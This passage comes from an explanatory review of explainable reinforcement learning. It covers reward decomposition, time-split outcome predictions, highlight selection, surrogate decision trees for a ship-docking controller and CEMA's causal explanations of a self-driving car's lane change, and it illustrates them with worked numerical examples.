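At the junction, d is 5 and the safety gain alone is 5.5, so the lower collision risk is enough to explain why the car waits despite the lost progress. Waiting also improves comfort, but the explanation doesn't need to include that. If the collision value of waiting were −1.5, the safety gain would shrink to 4.5 and the explanation would have to include comfort as well. A second set, MSX⁻, lists the disadvantages that make every item in the first set necessary. With the smaller safety gain, it would contain progress, because safety alone could not offset the loss of 5.

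Comparing two actions' values for each kind of reward directly answers the contrastive question of why the agent chose one action over another. The comparison is quick because a network that outputs a separate value for each kind of reward has already computed these values when it picks the action, so only a few subtractions remain. If the agent always takes the action with the highest total, these values also add up to the total that determined its choice.

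### Learning the parts together

The agent has to learn the separate values from experience, and learning each one independently produces misleading explanations. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), does this by training each part as if no other reward existed. At the junction, its progress value would be for a car that always drives on, and its collision value would be for a car that never moves. No car can do both, so adding the two values gives a total that is too high.

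Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ that has the highest total value in the next state, s′, and move every part towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of kind c that the agent has just received and γ is the discount factor. All the parts then describe the same policy. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state.

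They compared the methods in Cliffworld, a grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs that is small enough to calculate the correct values. Their method ended with almost no error, while HRA's values stayed far off. In the square just below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. Moving up would have earned the treasure and ended the game. The separate values showed that the agent didn't move up because HRA valued the other moves as if they led to both the treasure and some gold it could fetch first, although its actual policy fetched neither.

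The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Its reward includes shaping rewards, which are extra points that designers add to speed up learning, such as points for being close to the landing pad. Near the ground, the shaping rewards for speed and distance decided the action, and the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, although one would expect it to matter most. The HRA agent also assigned large positive values to penalties, which can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser that trained the network. An engineer who saw only the total value of each action would struggle to notice either problem.

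### Splitting the outcome by time step

The −6 for collision risk at the junction does not show when the danger would arise. Temporal Policy Decomposition, which Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, divides an expected outcome by future time step:

O_h(s, a) = E[ outcome at step h, if the agent takes a in s and then follows its policy ]

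where E stands for the average. The outcome can be a reward, and the discounted sum of these averages is then the ordinary action value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_h γʰ O_h(s, a)

It can also be an event, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. O_h is then the probability of the event at step h.

Suppose that a collision at the junction costs 100 points and that there is no discounting. A value of −6 then means a 6% chance of a collision, which might spread over the next five seconds like this:

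| Chance of a collision | 1st second | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.5% | 4% | 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If the car goes, most of the danger comes between one and two seconds from now, when it would be in the path of crossing traffic. If it waits, there is a small risk later, once it sets off. If the whole 6% risk of going fell between four and five seconds from now instead, the danger would lie beyond the junction, perhaps where the road merges with another, and a short wait might not help. The split by kind of reward would look the same in both cases. A safety driver can also check the time split by looking at whether another vehicle is about to cross.

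To learn these probabilities, Ruggeri and colleagues use fixed-horizon predictions. Let F_h(s, a) be the expected total of the outcome over the next h steps, with F₀ = 0. After the agent takes action a in state s, it observes an outcome o and arrives in state s′. The method then moves F_h(s, a) towards

o + γ F_{h−1}(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. The predictions build on one another:

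1. The one-step prediction learns from the immediate outcome.
2. The two-step prediction adds the one-step prediction for the next state, the three-step prediction adds the two-step one, and so on up to the longest horizon.
3. Subtracting neighbouring totals gives the outcome at each step: O_h = (F_{h+1} − F_h) / γʰ, where h = 0 is the current step.

For "go", the chance of a collision is 0.5% within one second, 4.5% within two and 6% within three. The first, second and third seconds therefore add 0.5%, 4% and 1.5%, as in the table.

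Only a′ has to come from the policy, so the agent can try other actions during training and learn what they lead to. Otherwise, it could not compare the action it chose with one its policy never chooses. A car would have to try these other actions in a simulator.

### A taxi with limited fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger on a grid and drops them off at a destination. They added fuel and traffic to the game. Each move uses one unit of fuel, including the one in ten that fail. A pick-up earns 10 points and a drop-off 20, while each move loses 1 point and running out of fuel loses 100. They trained a near-optimal policy and then a separate predictor for each of six events, such as refuelling or running out of fuel, over a horizon of 30 steps. They trained each predictor for ten times as many steps as the policy.

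With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first, between steps 4 and 12, and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. These predictions show the fuel level at which the plan changes.

In another state, the policy moved south instead of east. Moving south was likely to lead to a pick-up at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but it also had a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east required a long detour to refuel, and the predicted losses from running out of fuel were in the end similar for both actions. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that developers could use such predictions to adjust the penalty for failure, and a 50% risk seems like a reason to reconsider it.

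The game is small enough to calculate the true probabilities. Over the states that the taxi met in 10,000 episodes, the mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 2.4 percentage points. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, but the largest errors are less reassuring:

| Largest error, in percentage points | Action the policy chose | Other actions |
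|---|---|---|
| Running out of fuel | 17 | 34 |
| Dropping off the passenger | 12 | 44 |
| Moving | 28 | 78 |

A contrastive explanation depends on the predictions in both columns, so an occasional large error in the second could reverse the explanation. The errors were also mostly underestimates, because every prediction starts at zero and information about later events takes time to spread back. An undertrained predictor in a car would therefore tend to underestimate the chance of a collision.

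The taxi's values fit in a table, but values for camera images can't. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) built a similar time split into neural networks that play Atari games from the screen. For each action, the network outputs the next 40 expected rewards and one more value for everything later, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. They retrained existing agents to do this, so the explanations are about the retrained agents, not the originals. The retrained agents scored close to the originals, and training was about 10% slower.

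Towers and colleagues could also draw a separate heat map for each future reward. In Breakout, the prediction for the next step depended mainly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. An ordinary heat map mixes the two. For a car that issues ten commands per second, 40 steps would be only four seconds. However, the method can group steps, so that six outputs cover 30 steps in blocks of five, although this makes the timing less precise.

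### Which moments to show a person

Few people would sit through hours of driving to learn how a car behaves. Action values can help to select the moments worth watching. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

If all actions lead to about the same return, the choice hardly matters. The junction's importance is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, keeps the five most important states it finds, and shows each in a 40-step clip that includes what happened just before and after.

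Forty people watched clips of two Pac-Man agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but a second experiment with 48 people found it for all three. A variant that avoids similar clips helped further with the hardest pair.

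The clips from the start were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, possibly because the strongest took more risks early on. A short test ride in a self-driving car might mislead people in the same way. People's confidence also did not reliably indicate whether they had chosen correctly.

Under this formula, a single disastrous option can make an ordinary moment count as important. If the car at the junction could also swerve into oncoming traffic, with a value of −50, the importance would jump from 1.5 to 52.5, although the real choice would still be between going and waiting. A car can do something disastrous on almost any road, so nearly every moment would count as important. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may not make sense with many possible actions. They also point out that it relies on the agent's own values, so a poor agent may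 rank the wrong moments highly. For example, a car that has not learned that vans can hide pedestrians would probably leave the van out of its highlights.

### Reward charts on a simulated highway

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) wanted to show people videos of an agent's chosen action next to its second choice in a highway driving simulator. They first selected moments with a large gap in value between the two actions, but the car returned to its original path right after the alternative action, so the two videos looked almost identical. They switched to moments where the expected return still differed after seven steps.

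Two studies then tested whether reward decomposition helps people understand driving agents. The three agents received different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four moments per agent and said which of two rewards mattered more to that agent. The first study analysed answers from 115 people, who each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types other than the plain clips.

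| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 31% | – |
| Videos of the chosen and second-choice action | 42% | 40% |
| Bar chart of the value for each reward | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bar chart | 64% | 63% |

People who saw only the bar charts were wrong more than half the time. They did much better when they also had the videos, perhaps because they could see what a "lane change" value meant on the road. Yet 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last, and one called it too confusing. The charts also had no bar for collisions, although the agents lost points for them, so the study provides little evidence about how well people would understand a decision like the one at the junction.

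Longer chains of events may be harder still. *ACTER* (2024) showed 60 people simulated highway crashes, along with changes to the agent's earlier actions that would have prevented them. This information did not help non-experts diagnose and correct the failures.

### Rewards that do not split, and policies without rewards

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out that reward decomposition requires an agent and a reward function that suit it from the start. Some driving agents meet this condition. For example, *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a reward that is the sum of efficiency, comfort, risk and collision terms. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates part of the preparation by having a language model rewrite a reward function's code as a list of named components.

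Other driving rewards multiply their terms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the planner CaRL, which mainly rewards completing the route and multiplies that reward by penalties for some infractions. *DriveZero* (2026) multiplies six scores between 0 and 1, including comfort, speeding and time to collision, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a serious fault on another.

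This is a sensible way to train a car, but a product has no natural division into parts. Suppose the time-to-collision score is 0, comfort is 0.5 and the rest are 1. The product is 0, and raising comfort to 1 changes nothing unless the car also keeps a safe distance, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to comfort. *DriveZero* assigns the parts using a fixed rule based on how far the scores fall short, and they add up exactly to the reward. A different rule could produce parts that also add up exactly but give a different bar chart, so the chart partly reflects the choice of rule.

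An agent can learn wrong values even when its reward splits cleanly into parts. If it never met a case like the van with the hidden pedestrian in training, its collision value for driving on might be close to zero. A bar chart would show this number correctly, and the passenger would conclude that the road is clear. To catch the error, engineers would have to run the scene many times in a simulator, with and without someone behind the van, and count the collisions.

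A policy that learned by imitation has no reward to split, but event predictions can still partly explain its actions, because the method of Ruggeri and colleagues needs only the policy and an environment to run it in. Engineers could run an imitation-trained planner in a simulator and learn the probability of a collision or hard braking at each future step.

When an agent picks the action with the highest value, the expected consequences determine its choice, so citing them explains it. An imitation policy, however, may wait at a junction only because human drivers did so in similar recordings. The prediction that waiting cuts the risk of a collision from 6% to 0.5% could then be accurate without explaining why the car waited.

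Many reinforcement-learning agents use actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value to guide the actor's training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the split of value estimates by kind of reward to these methods and uses it to find out why training goes wrong. The critic's estimates shaped the actor's policy, so they are relevant to its behavior, but the actor does not use them when choosing actions on the road.

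## A readable copy of the controller running in real time

When a network chooses actions without comparing their values, engineers have no values to inspect. They can instead get an explanation from a surrogate model. LIME fits a new surrogate for each input, but engineers can also train a single surrogate in advance to copy the whole policy, then run it alongside the network.

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, did this for a simulated ship in Trondheim harbour. A neural network steers the ship to its berth at the quay from up to 400 metres away. It learned by reinforcement learning over about six million steps, and it is small, with two hidden layers of 400 neurons. It has nine inputs:

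- the distance to the berth, ahead and to the side, and the difference between the ship's heading and the heading it needs there
- the ship's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn
- the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle
- whether the ship has hit anything

The network's five outputs are the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters at the stern, and the sideways force of a third thruster at the bow. The network stays in control throughout, while a linear model tree receives the same inputs, calculates its own version of the five outputs and scores each input's contribution.

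### Growing the tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which compares one input with a threshold, such as whether the ship is more than 50 metres from the berth. The answers lead to a leaf, which holds the output. A linear model tree replaces the fixed output of an ordinary tree with a weighted sum of the inputs. Each leaf of the docking tree has five of these sums, one per command.

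Gjærum and colleagues grow the tree like this:

1. Record many states, together with the network's commands in each.
2. Start with a single leaf that covers every state, and fit its weighted sums to the recordings.
3. For each leaf, try splitting the states in two at various thresholds of each input. Fit new sums on both sides and see how much closer they come to the network's commands.
4. Make the most useful split, provided that both sides keep a minimum number of recordings. Repeat until the tree reaches its maximum number of leaves.

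This procedure is greedy, so it never finds an excellent split that is only available after a poor one. Small random changes to the thresholds and the choice of leaf help a little, because each run then grows a different tree. Capping the number of leaves, rather than the depth, lets the tree grow deep where the steering is complicated and stay shallow elsewhere. The finished tree had 681 leaves, between 5 and 15 questions deep.

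The hardest part was getting a balanced set of recordings. An imitator makes small errors, drifts into states that the original controller rarely visits, and has few examples to follow there. Gjærum and colleagues therefore built a first tree from randomly sampled states, let it steer the ship, and collected more samples from the episodes that ended badly. They repeated this for ten rounds and kept the ninth tree, which did best on separate data.

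### From a leaf to an explanation

In a leaf, each command is y = Σ a_f x_f + C, where x_f is the value of input f, a_f is its coefficient and C is a constant. The score of an input is its term as a share of all the terms:

I_f = a_f x_f / Σⱼ |aⱼ xⱼ|

Suppose that one leaf sets the force of the bow thruster, in kilonewtons (kN), to

3 × (sideways distance to berth) − 40 × (sideways speed) − 0.5 × (distance to obstacle) + 2

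In an example with invented numbers, the berth is 8 metres to the side, the ship is drifting towards it at 0.3 metres per second and the nearest obstacle is 8 metres away. The three terms are then 24, −12 and −4, and the thruster pushes with 24 − 12 − 4 + 2 = 10 kN. The sizes of the terms add up to 40, so the scores are 60%, −30% and −10%. The distance to the berth produced the push towards the quay, and the ship's existing speed reduced it.

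The formula has a weakness at the berth, where the distances and the heading difference are all close to zero. Their terms are probably close to zero too, no matter how strongly the controller would react if the ship drifted. In one episode, the two obstacle inputs got the highest scores for every command once the ship had arrived. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct because those inputs were still changing while the ship's position was almost constant. But the position may have been constant because the controller was holding the ship in place.

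The scores also leave out the questions that led to the leaf. Suppose that a van within 20 metres sends a car's tree to a leaf that always brakes at 0.4. All the coefficients in that leaf are zero, so the formula gives no explanation, although the van is the only reason the car brakes. A follow-up by Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021), *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, acknowledges this gap but warns against simply adding the path to the explanation, because trees can contain irrelevant splits.

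Nine inputs and five commands give 45 scores at every step, far too many for a sailor who may have to intervene. The follow-up proposes a simpler display that ignores each score's sign, adds the scores across commands and groups the inputs into distance, speed, obstacle and heading. The sailor can see that speed mattered, but not whether it increased or reduced the thrust. Gjærum and colleagues had not yet tested the display with users.

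### How closely the tree follows the network

The explanations are only as valid as the copy is accurate, as Gjærum (2023) points out in a doctoral thesis on this work. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two measures that researchers used for an earlier type of linear tree. Fidelity is how closely the copy's outputs match the original controller's, and play performance is how closely the copy's rewards match the original's when the copy acts on its own.

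To measure fidelity, Gjærum and colleagues gave the tree and the network the same inputs in 1,000 episodes with random starting points. The tree's average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each command's range. The follow-up cut this to around 2% or less by letting the tree use its inputs only in a fixed order, starting with the position and heading relative to the berth, then the obstacle, then the speeds.

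| Average error | Range of the command | First tree (681 leaves) | Later tree (312 leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, stern thruster 1 | −70 to 100 kN | 15.8 kN | 3.6 kN |
| Force, stern thruster 2 | −70 to 100 kN | 14.2 kN | 3.3 kN |
| Angle, stern thruster 1 | −90° to 90° | 16.6° | 2.5° |
| Angle, stern thruster 2 | −90° to 90° | 13.8° | 3.7° |
| Force, bow thruster | −50 to 50 kN | 9.1 kN | 1.3 kN |

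Even a 100-leaf tree with ordered inputs was more accurate than a 467-leaf tree without them, so knowledge of how ships navigate apparently helped more than extra leaves.

Average errors are hard to interpret. A large error in a thruster's angle may be harmless if the thruster produces no force. But small errors in several commands can add up to a very different push on the ship. The later tree's errors are also uneven. For the first stern thruster, their standard deviation is 7.8 kN, more than twice the average error, which suggests many tiny errors and a few large ones.

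To test performance, the first paper let the tree steer by itself and counted any contact with an obstacle as a failure. The tree failed about 3% more often than the network. The paper does not give either controller's success rate, so it is unclear whether the tree crashed about three more times in every hundred runs or had about 3% more crashes than the network. When the tree crashed and the network did not, their paths were usually similar until the end.

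The two models differed most in runs where the network crashed. This is a serious problem, since a crash is when people most want an explanation. But Gjærum and colleagues suggest putting the disagreement to use. Because both models run at the same time, the system can compare their commands at every step and alert a human supervisor when they diverge. LIME and SHAP don't include a continuous check like this.

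The tree can closely match the network's commands while relying on different inputs. As the ship approaches the quay, the distance to the berth and the distance to the nearest obstacle shrink together. If the network steers by the first and the tree by the second, their commands could be nearly identical, but the tree's scores would attribute the network's commands to the wrong input. The errors in the table measure only differences in output, so they can't be used to detect this.

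### Running times

Once the tree exists, explaining all five commands takes at most 15 comparisons and 45 multiplications, plus some adding and dividing, which a modern computer does almost instantly. LIME and most versions of SHAP have to query the network many times for each explanation. Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas compared all three methods on the docking agent in 2021, and Saulières reports that they found LIME too slow for real-time use.

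Explanation times measured on other agents vary greatly. *XRL-Bench* (2024) used a desktop processor to time seven explanation methods on game-playing agents. *ADESSE* (2024) timed LIME and SHAP on agents that advise people, for example on where to send taxis.

| Method | Agent | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All seven methods | Lunar Lander | under 0.15 s |
| TabularSHAP | Dunk City Dynasty, a basketball game | 0.003 s |
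| GradientSHAP and TabularLIME | Dunk City Dynasty | about 10 s |
| DeepSHAP | Breakout | 0.234 s |
| LIME | Advisers | a few seconds |
| SHAP | Advisers | over 2 minutes for most models |

These times come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that the speed advantage of trees depends on the number of inputs. The docking ship has only nine inputs, which makes it more like Lunar Lander than the basketball game, so a well-optimised version of SHAP might be fast enough to explain its decisions in real time. However, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* describes computational cost as an obstacle to using Shapley values and proposes a faster approximation.

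Some fast versions of SHAP also rely on a copy. Saulières describes one that trains a set of decision trees on the agent's recorded behaviour and calculates SHAP values for the trees. It is fast for the same reason as the docking tree, and its scores also describe the copy rather than the agent.

### Counterfactuals from the tree

The tree can also help to answer questions such as "why this much thrust and not less?" Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, use it to find a similar state in which the network would have acted differently:

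1. Find the leaf for the current state, and order the leaves by how close they are to it in the tree.
2. Within each nearby leaf, search for a state that changes the command a lot while changing few inputs, and those as little as possible. If someone has asked about a particular command, search for a state that comes close to it.
3. Give that state to the network and record what the network does.

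The result might be "if the ship had been moving 0.2 metres per second slower, the network would have used 15 kN less reverse thrust". Producing such a result took 0.036 seconds on average for the docking ship, with its 312-leaf tree, and 0.21 seconds for a simulated pendulum with a 220-leaf tree.

The third step largely avoids the problem of explaining the copy instead of the network. The tree is used only to find candidate states, and the stated action comes from the network, so the counterfactual is true even if the tree is wrong. It may still be unhelpful. If someone asks why the ship did not reverse, the search may return a state where the tree predicts reversing but the network still goes forwards. The search can also miss a better example. Two almost identical states can lie on opposite sides of the tree's first split, and a search starting from one would reach the other last.

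Some counterfactuals are physically impossible. The pendulum's inputs included the horizontal and vertical position of its free end, and changing just one almost always puts the end off the circle it moves along. Replacing the two coordinates with an angle solved the problem. Gjærum and colleagues expect this to be much harder for the ship, where many inputs depend on one another.

### Letting the copy steer

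The main objection to surrogate models is that an accurate explanation of the copy may be false of the controller. *SPOT* (2025) similarly argues that LIME and SHAP can be incomplete or misleading, and favors policies that people can read directly. The follow-up on docking notes that letting the tree steer would guarantee correct scores, but its network still steered better than its trees. In a 2020 master's thesis, *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a tree that replaced a path-following network also performed slightly worse.

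Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, obtained trees that lost nothing. Their method, VIPER, also lets the tree act, records the states it reaches and labels them with the network's choices. It then trains the next tree mostly on the states where a mistake would be costly. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network expects from state s and the second term is the value of the worst action. This is nearly the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. In the van example from the first section, braking is worth 0.81 and keeping speed about −5.5, so the weight is 6.3. On an empty road, keeping speed is worth 2.71 and braking 0.81, and the weight is only 1.9. The tree would therefore train on the van about three times as often as on an equally common stretch of empty road.

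The weighting matters because a copy can match the network's decisions nearly all the time and still fail at the moment that decides the outcome. VIPER's trees were about a tenth of the size of those from an unweighted method. They performed perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes in the video game Pong, in a simplified version of Pong, and in cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

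Trees also make it practical to prove mathematically how a controller will behave. In simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues wanted to show that a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The tree and the movement of the ball both follow linear rules within each region, so they could write the claim as a large set of inequalities and use standard software to search for an exception. The software found one, even though the tree had a perfect score in play. When they made the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree never loses.

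A ship that needs five coordinated commands is a much harder case than Pong. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the network well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. An engineer could follow one decision through the docking tree, but the whole tree would be too large for anyone to keep in mind. If each leaf uses every input, 681 leaves with five sums each contain about 34,000 numbers, compared with roughly 166,000 in the network.

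Recent work tries to make trees smaller and better. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) copies a network into a tree and then removes branches step by step, so that people can see which rules disappear and how performance changes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) cites Vos and Verwer (2024) as showing that trees can match neural networks. Its own cart-pole tree highlights the rules behind each command as it runs. But finding the best tree is still difficult, because the number of possible trees grows so fast with depth that, according to *SPOT*, exhaustive search works only for very small problems.

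Ordinary computer programs are another readable option. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), AI agents controlling a robot in real time wrote programs to do so in 97% of sampled attempts. But in a soccer match where they had a graphics processor and a training library, the agents trained a policy by reinforcement learning in 17 of 20 attempts, and all four wins came from trained policies. This is weak evidence against programs, because only three attempts used no training. VIPER also starts with a network that already plays well, an advantage those agents lacked.

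The docking tree, VIPER's trees and the recent cart-pole tree all use a short list of meaningful inputs, such as distances and speeds. Even for Pong, Bastani and colleagues used positions and velocities instead of pixels. A tree that drove the car past the van would need another network to turn camera images into a list of road users. If that network dropped the pedestrian from the list, the tree's explanation could be that the car kept its speed because the road was clear, which would be correct about the tree's inputs but wrong about the road.

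## Simulating alternatives to explain a lane change

Some planners choose an action by simulating what the surrounding traffic might do next. Engineers can reuse these simulations to explain a decision without training a copy of the controller. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), which answers a passenger's questions this way.

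In CEMA's main example, a self-driving car is in the right-hand lane, approaching a T-junction. Another car cuts in from the left lane and starts to slow down, so the self-driving car plans to move left. If the passenger asks why, CEMA answers that changing lanes will shorten the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why it is quicker, CEMA answers first that the other car will be slower, and then that it will decelerate and turn right.

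### The planner that CEMA explains

The car's planner is IGP2 (Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning), which Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*. IGP2 assumes that every driver is heading for one of a few possible goals, such as the next exit, and drives fairly efficiently towards it. To estimate how likely a goal is, it compares two paths. One is the best path to that goal from where the driver was first seen. The other starts with what the driver has actually done and continues as well as possible from there. The likelihood of the observed driving, if that was the goal, is

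L = exp( r_actual − r_best )

where the two terms are the rewards of the two paths.

If the goal of the car that cut in is to turn right, moving into the right-hand lane and slowing down doesn't reduce its reward, so L = exp(0) = 1. If its goal is to go straight on, the same behaviour wastes time. Suppose this lowers the reward by 2 points. Then L = exp(−2), or about 0.14. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the car will turn right is now 1 / 1.14, or about 88%.

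IGP2 then runs 30 simulations. In each, it randomly draws a goal and a path for every other vehicle using these probabilities, and tries out a sequence of manoeuvres for its own car. It scores the result for travel time, smoothness and distance to the car in front, with a fixed penalty for a collision. IGP2 then chooses the manoeuvre with the highest action value.

The planner sometimes does things a passenger might question. In one scenario, it recognises that a car on the main road has stopped to let oncoming traffic pass before turning, and it uses the gap to pull out. Albrecht and colleagues found that the planner averaged 7.2 seconds of driving time, compared with 12.9 for a cautious version that always waited for priority traffic to clear.

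### Why people name one cause and not another

A lane change has countless causes, including the layout of the road and the invention of the car. To decide which to mention, CEMA uses a psychological theory called the counterfactual effect size model. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) ask why people say that lightning caused a forest fire but not that oxygen did, although the fire needed both. They propose that people imagine many ways events could have unfolded, mostly ones that are likely and close to what happened. People then judge that one event caused another if the two are highly correlated across these alternatives. Oxygen is present whether or not there is a fire, so its correlation with fire is weak.

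One of their examples is a game in which a player draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. In the first box, one ball in ten is green, and in the second, four in ten are blue. The rest are black. If people imagined alternatives according to these odds, winning would have a correlation of 0.61 with drawing the green ball and 0.25 with drawing a blue one. A winner would therefore mainly credit the green ball. (In the full theory, people's alternatives stay closer to what happened, which changes the numbers.)

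This way of judging picks out causes that are useful for predicting and influencing other situations, which Quillien (2020) calls "portable" causes in *When do we think that X caused Y?* The theory fitted people's judgements better than its rivals in four experiments by Quillien and Lucas, but it may yet be improved on. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested the leading models on a realistic situation with uncertain effects and both direct and more distant causes, which are also common in traffic. A new model did as well as the existing ones, but all of them had shortcomings.

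### From a question to an answer

CEMA replaces the alternatives that a person would imagine with simulated ones:

1. Turn the question into a structured record of the vehicle, the action, the tense and the type of question.
2. Rewind the scene to a moment before the lane change.
3. Simulate 100 futures from there, with the other vehicles' goals and paths drawn from IGP2's predictions.
4. For each future, record whether the car changes lanes, what the other vehicles do and how the car scores on each kind of reward.
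5. Rank the rewards and the other vehicles' behaviour by how strongly they go together with the lane change.
6. Turn the top results into a sentence with a program that follows fixed grammatical rules.

CEMA answers a "what if" question by searching for a simulated future in which the other vehicle behaves as the passenger suggests, then reporting what the self-driving car does in it.

IGP2 may assign some goals such low probabilities that 100 random draws would never include them. CEMA therefore adds 0.1 to each goal's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a vehicle has two possible goals with probabilities of 98% and 2%, the second probability rises to (0.02 + 0.1) / 1.2 = 10%. The simulated futures used for an explanation are thus more varied than those to which the planner assigns high probabilities.

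### Answers by mechanism

An explanation by mechanism names the behaviour of other vehicles that led to the action. CEMA describes this behaviour with yes-or-no features, such as whether a vehicle brakes, whether it is slower than the self-driving car, whether it stops and which manoeuvre it makes. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts the probability p of a lane change from the features:

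ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b + Σ w_f x_f

Here x_f is 1 if feature f is present and 0 if not, b is a constant, and the weight w_f is the feature's effect size.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car changes lanes in 60 of the 100 futures. The car ahead slows down in 55 of those 60 and in 8 of the other 40:

| | Lane change | No lane change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows | 55 | 8 | 63 |
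| Car ahead does not slow | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The self-driving car changes lanes in 87% of the futures in which the car ahead slows and in 14% of the others. The correlation is 0.73. If slowing is the only feature in the regression, its weight is

w = ln[ (55 / 8) / (5 / 32) ] = ln 44 ≈ 3.8

which is a very strong effect. With several features, the regression estimates all the weights together.

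The table doesn't prove that the slowing made the car change lanes. If the car ahead slows exactly when it is about to turn right, the numbers for "slows" and "turns right" are identical, and the regression can't separate their effects. Causation could also run the other way. IGP2's simulated vehicles keep their distance automatically, so a car in the left lane may brake because the self-driving car has just pulled in front of it. That braking would be correlated with the lane change without having caused it.

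Even so, this is better evidence than the same table from recorded traffic would be, because the simulator draws the other drivers' goals at random. To isolate the effect of slowing, an engineer could rerun the 55 futures with both slowing and a lane change, force the car ahead to keep its speed, and count how many lane changes remain.

Conditions that never vary receive no weight. The junction is in all 100 futures, so it can't appear in the answer, even though it is why the car ahead slows down. Leaving out such a condition usually makes the answer clearer, just as we leave out oxygen when explaining a forest fire. But an engineer who wants to know whether the road layout contributed would have to vary it.

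CEMA also splits each future at the start of the action in question and calculates separate weights for the time before and after, because opposite effects could otherwise cancel out. Suppose that the other car is 2 metres per second faster than the self-driving car for three seconds while it cuts in, and 2 metres per second slower for the next three. Its average relative speed is zero, so without the split CEMA would record that both cars drove at the same speed. With the split, the explanation can include both that the other car was faster when it cut in and that it is now slower and in the way. Gyevnar and colleagues found both causes in the lane-change scenario.

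### Answers by purpose

An explanation by purpose tells the passenger what the action achieves. For each kind of reward c, CEMA calculates

Δ_c = (average of c in futures with the lane change) − (average of c in futures without it)

and mentions the largest difference first. This resembles splitting an action value by kind of reward, but the averages come from simulated drives instead of a trained network. In the lane-change scenario, the largest difference was in the time to the goal. The order depends on the scale of each reward, because the calculation compares quantities as different as seconds and sideways acceleration.

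Gyevnar and colleagues borrow this formula from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Here the planner decides when to change lanes, and it does so mostly when the car ahead slows. This can distort the averages. Suppose that the 100 futures from the earlier table have these average times to the goal:

| | Lane change | No lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows | 12 s (55 futures) | 16 s (8 futures) |
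| Car ahead does not slow | 11 s (5 futures) | 10 s (32 futures) |
| All futures | 11.9 s | 11.2 s |

The self-driving car usually changes lanes when the car ahead slows, and doing so then saves four seconds. But the overall averages suggest that changing lanes adds 0.7 seconds, so CEMA would wrongly tell the passenger that it takes longer.

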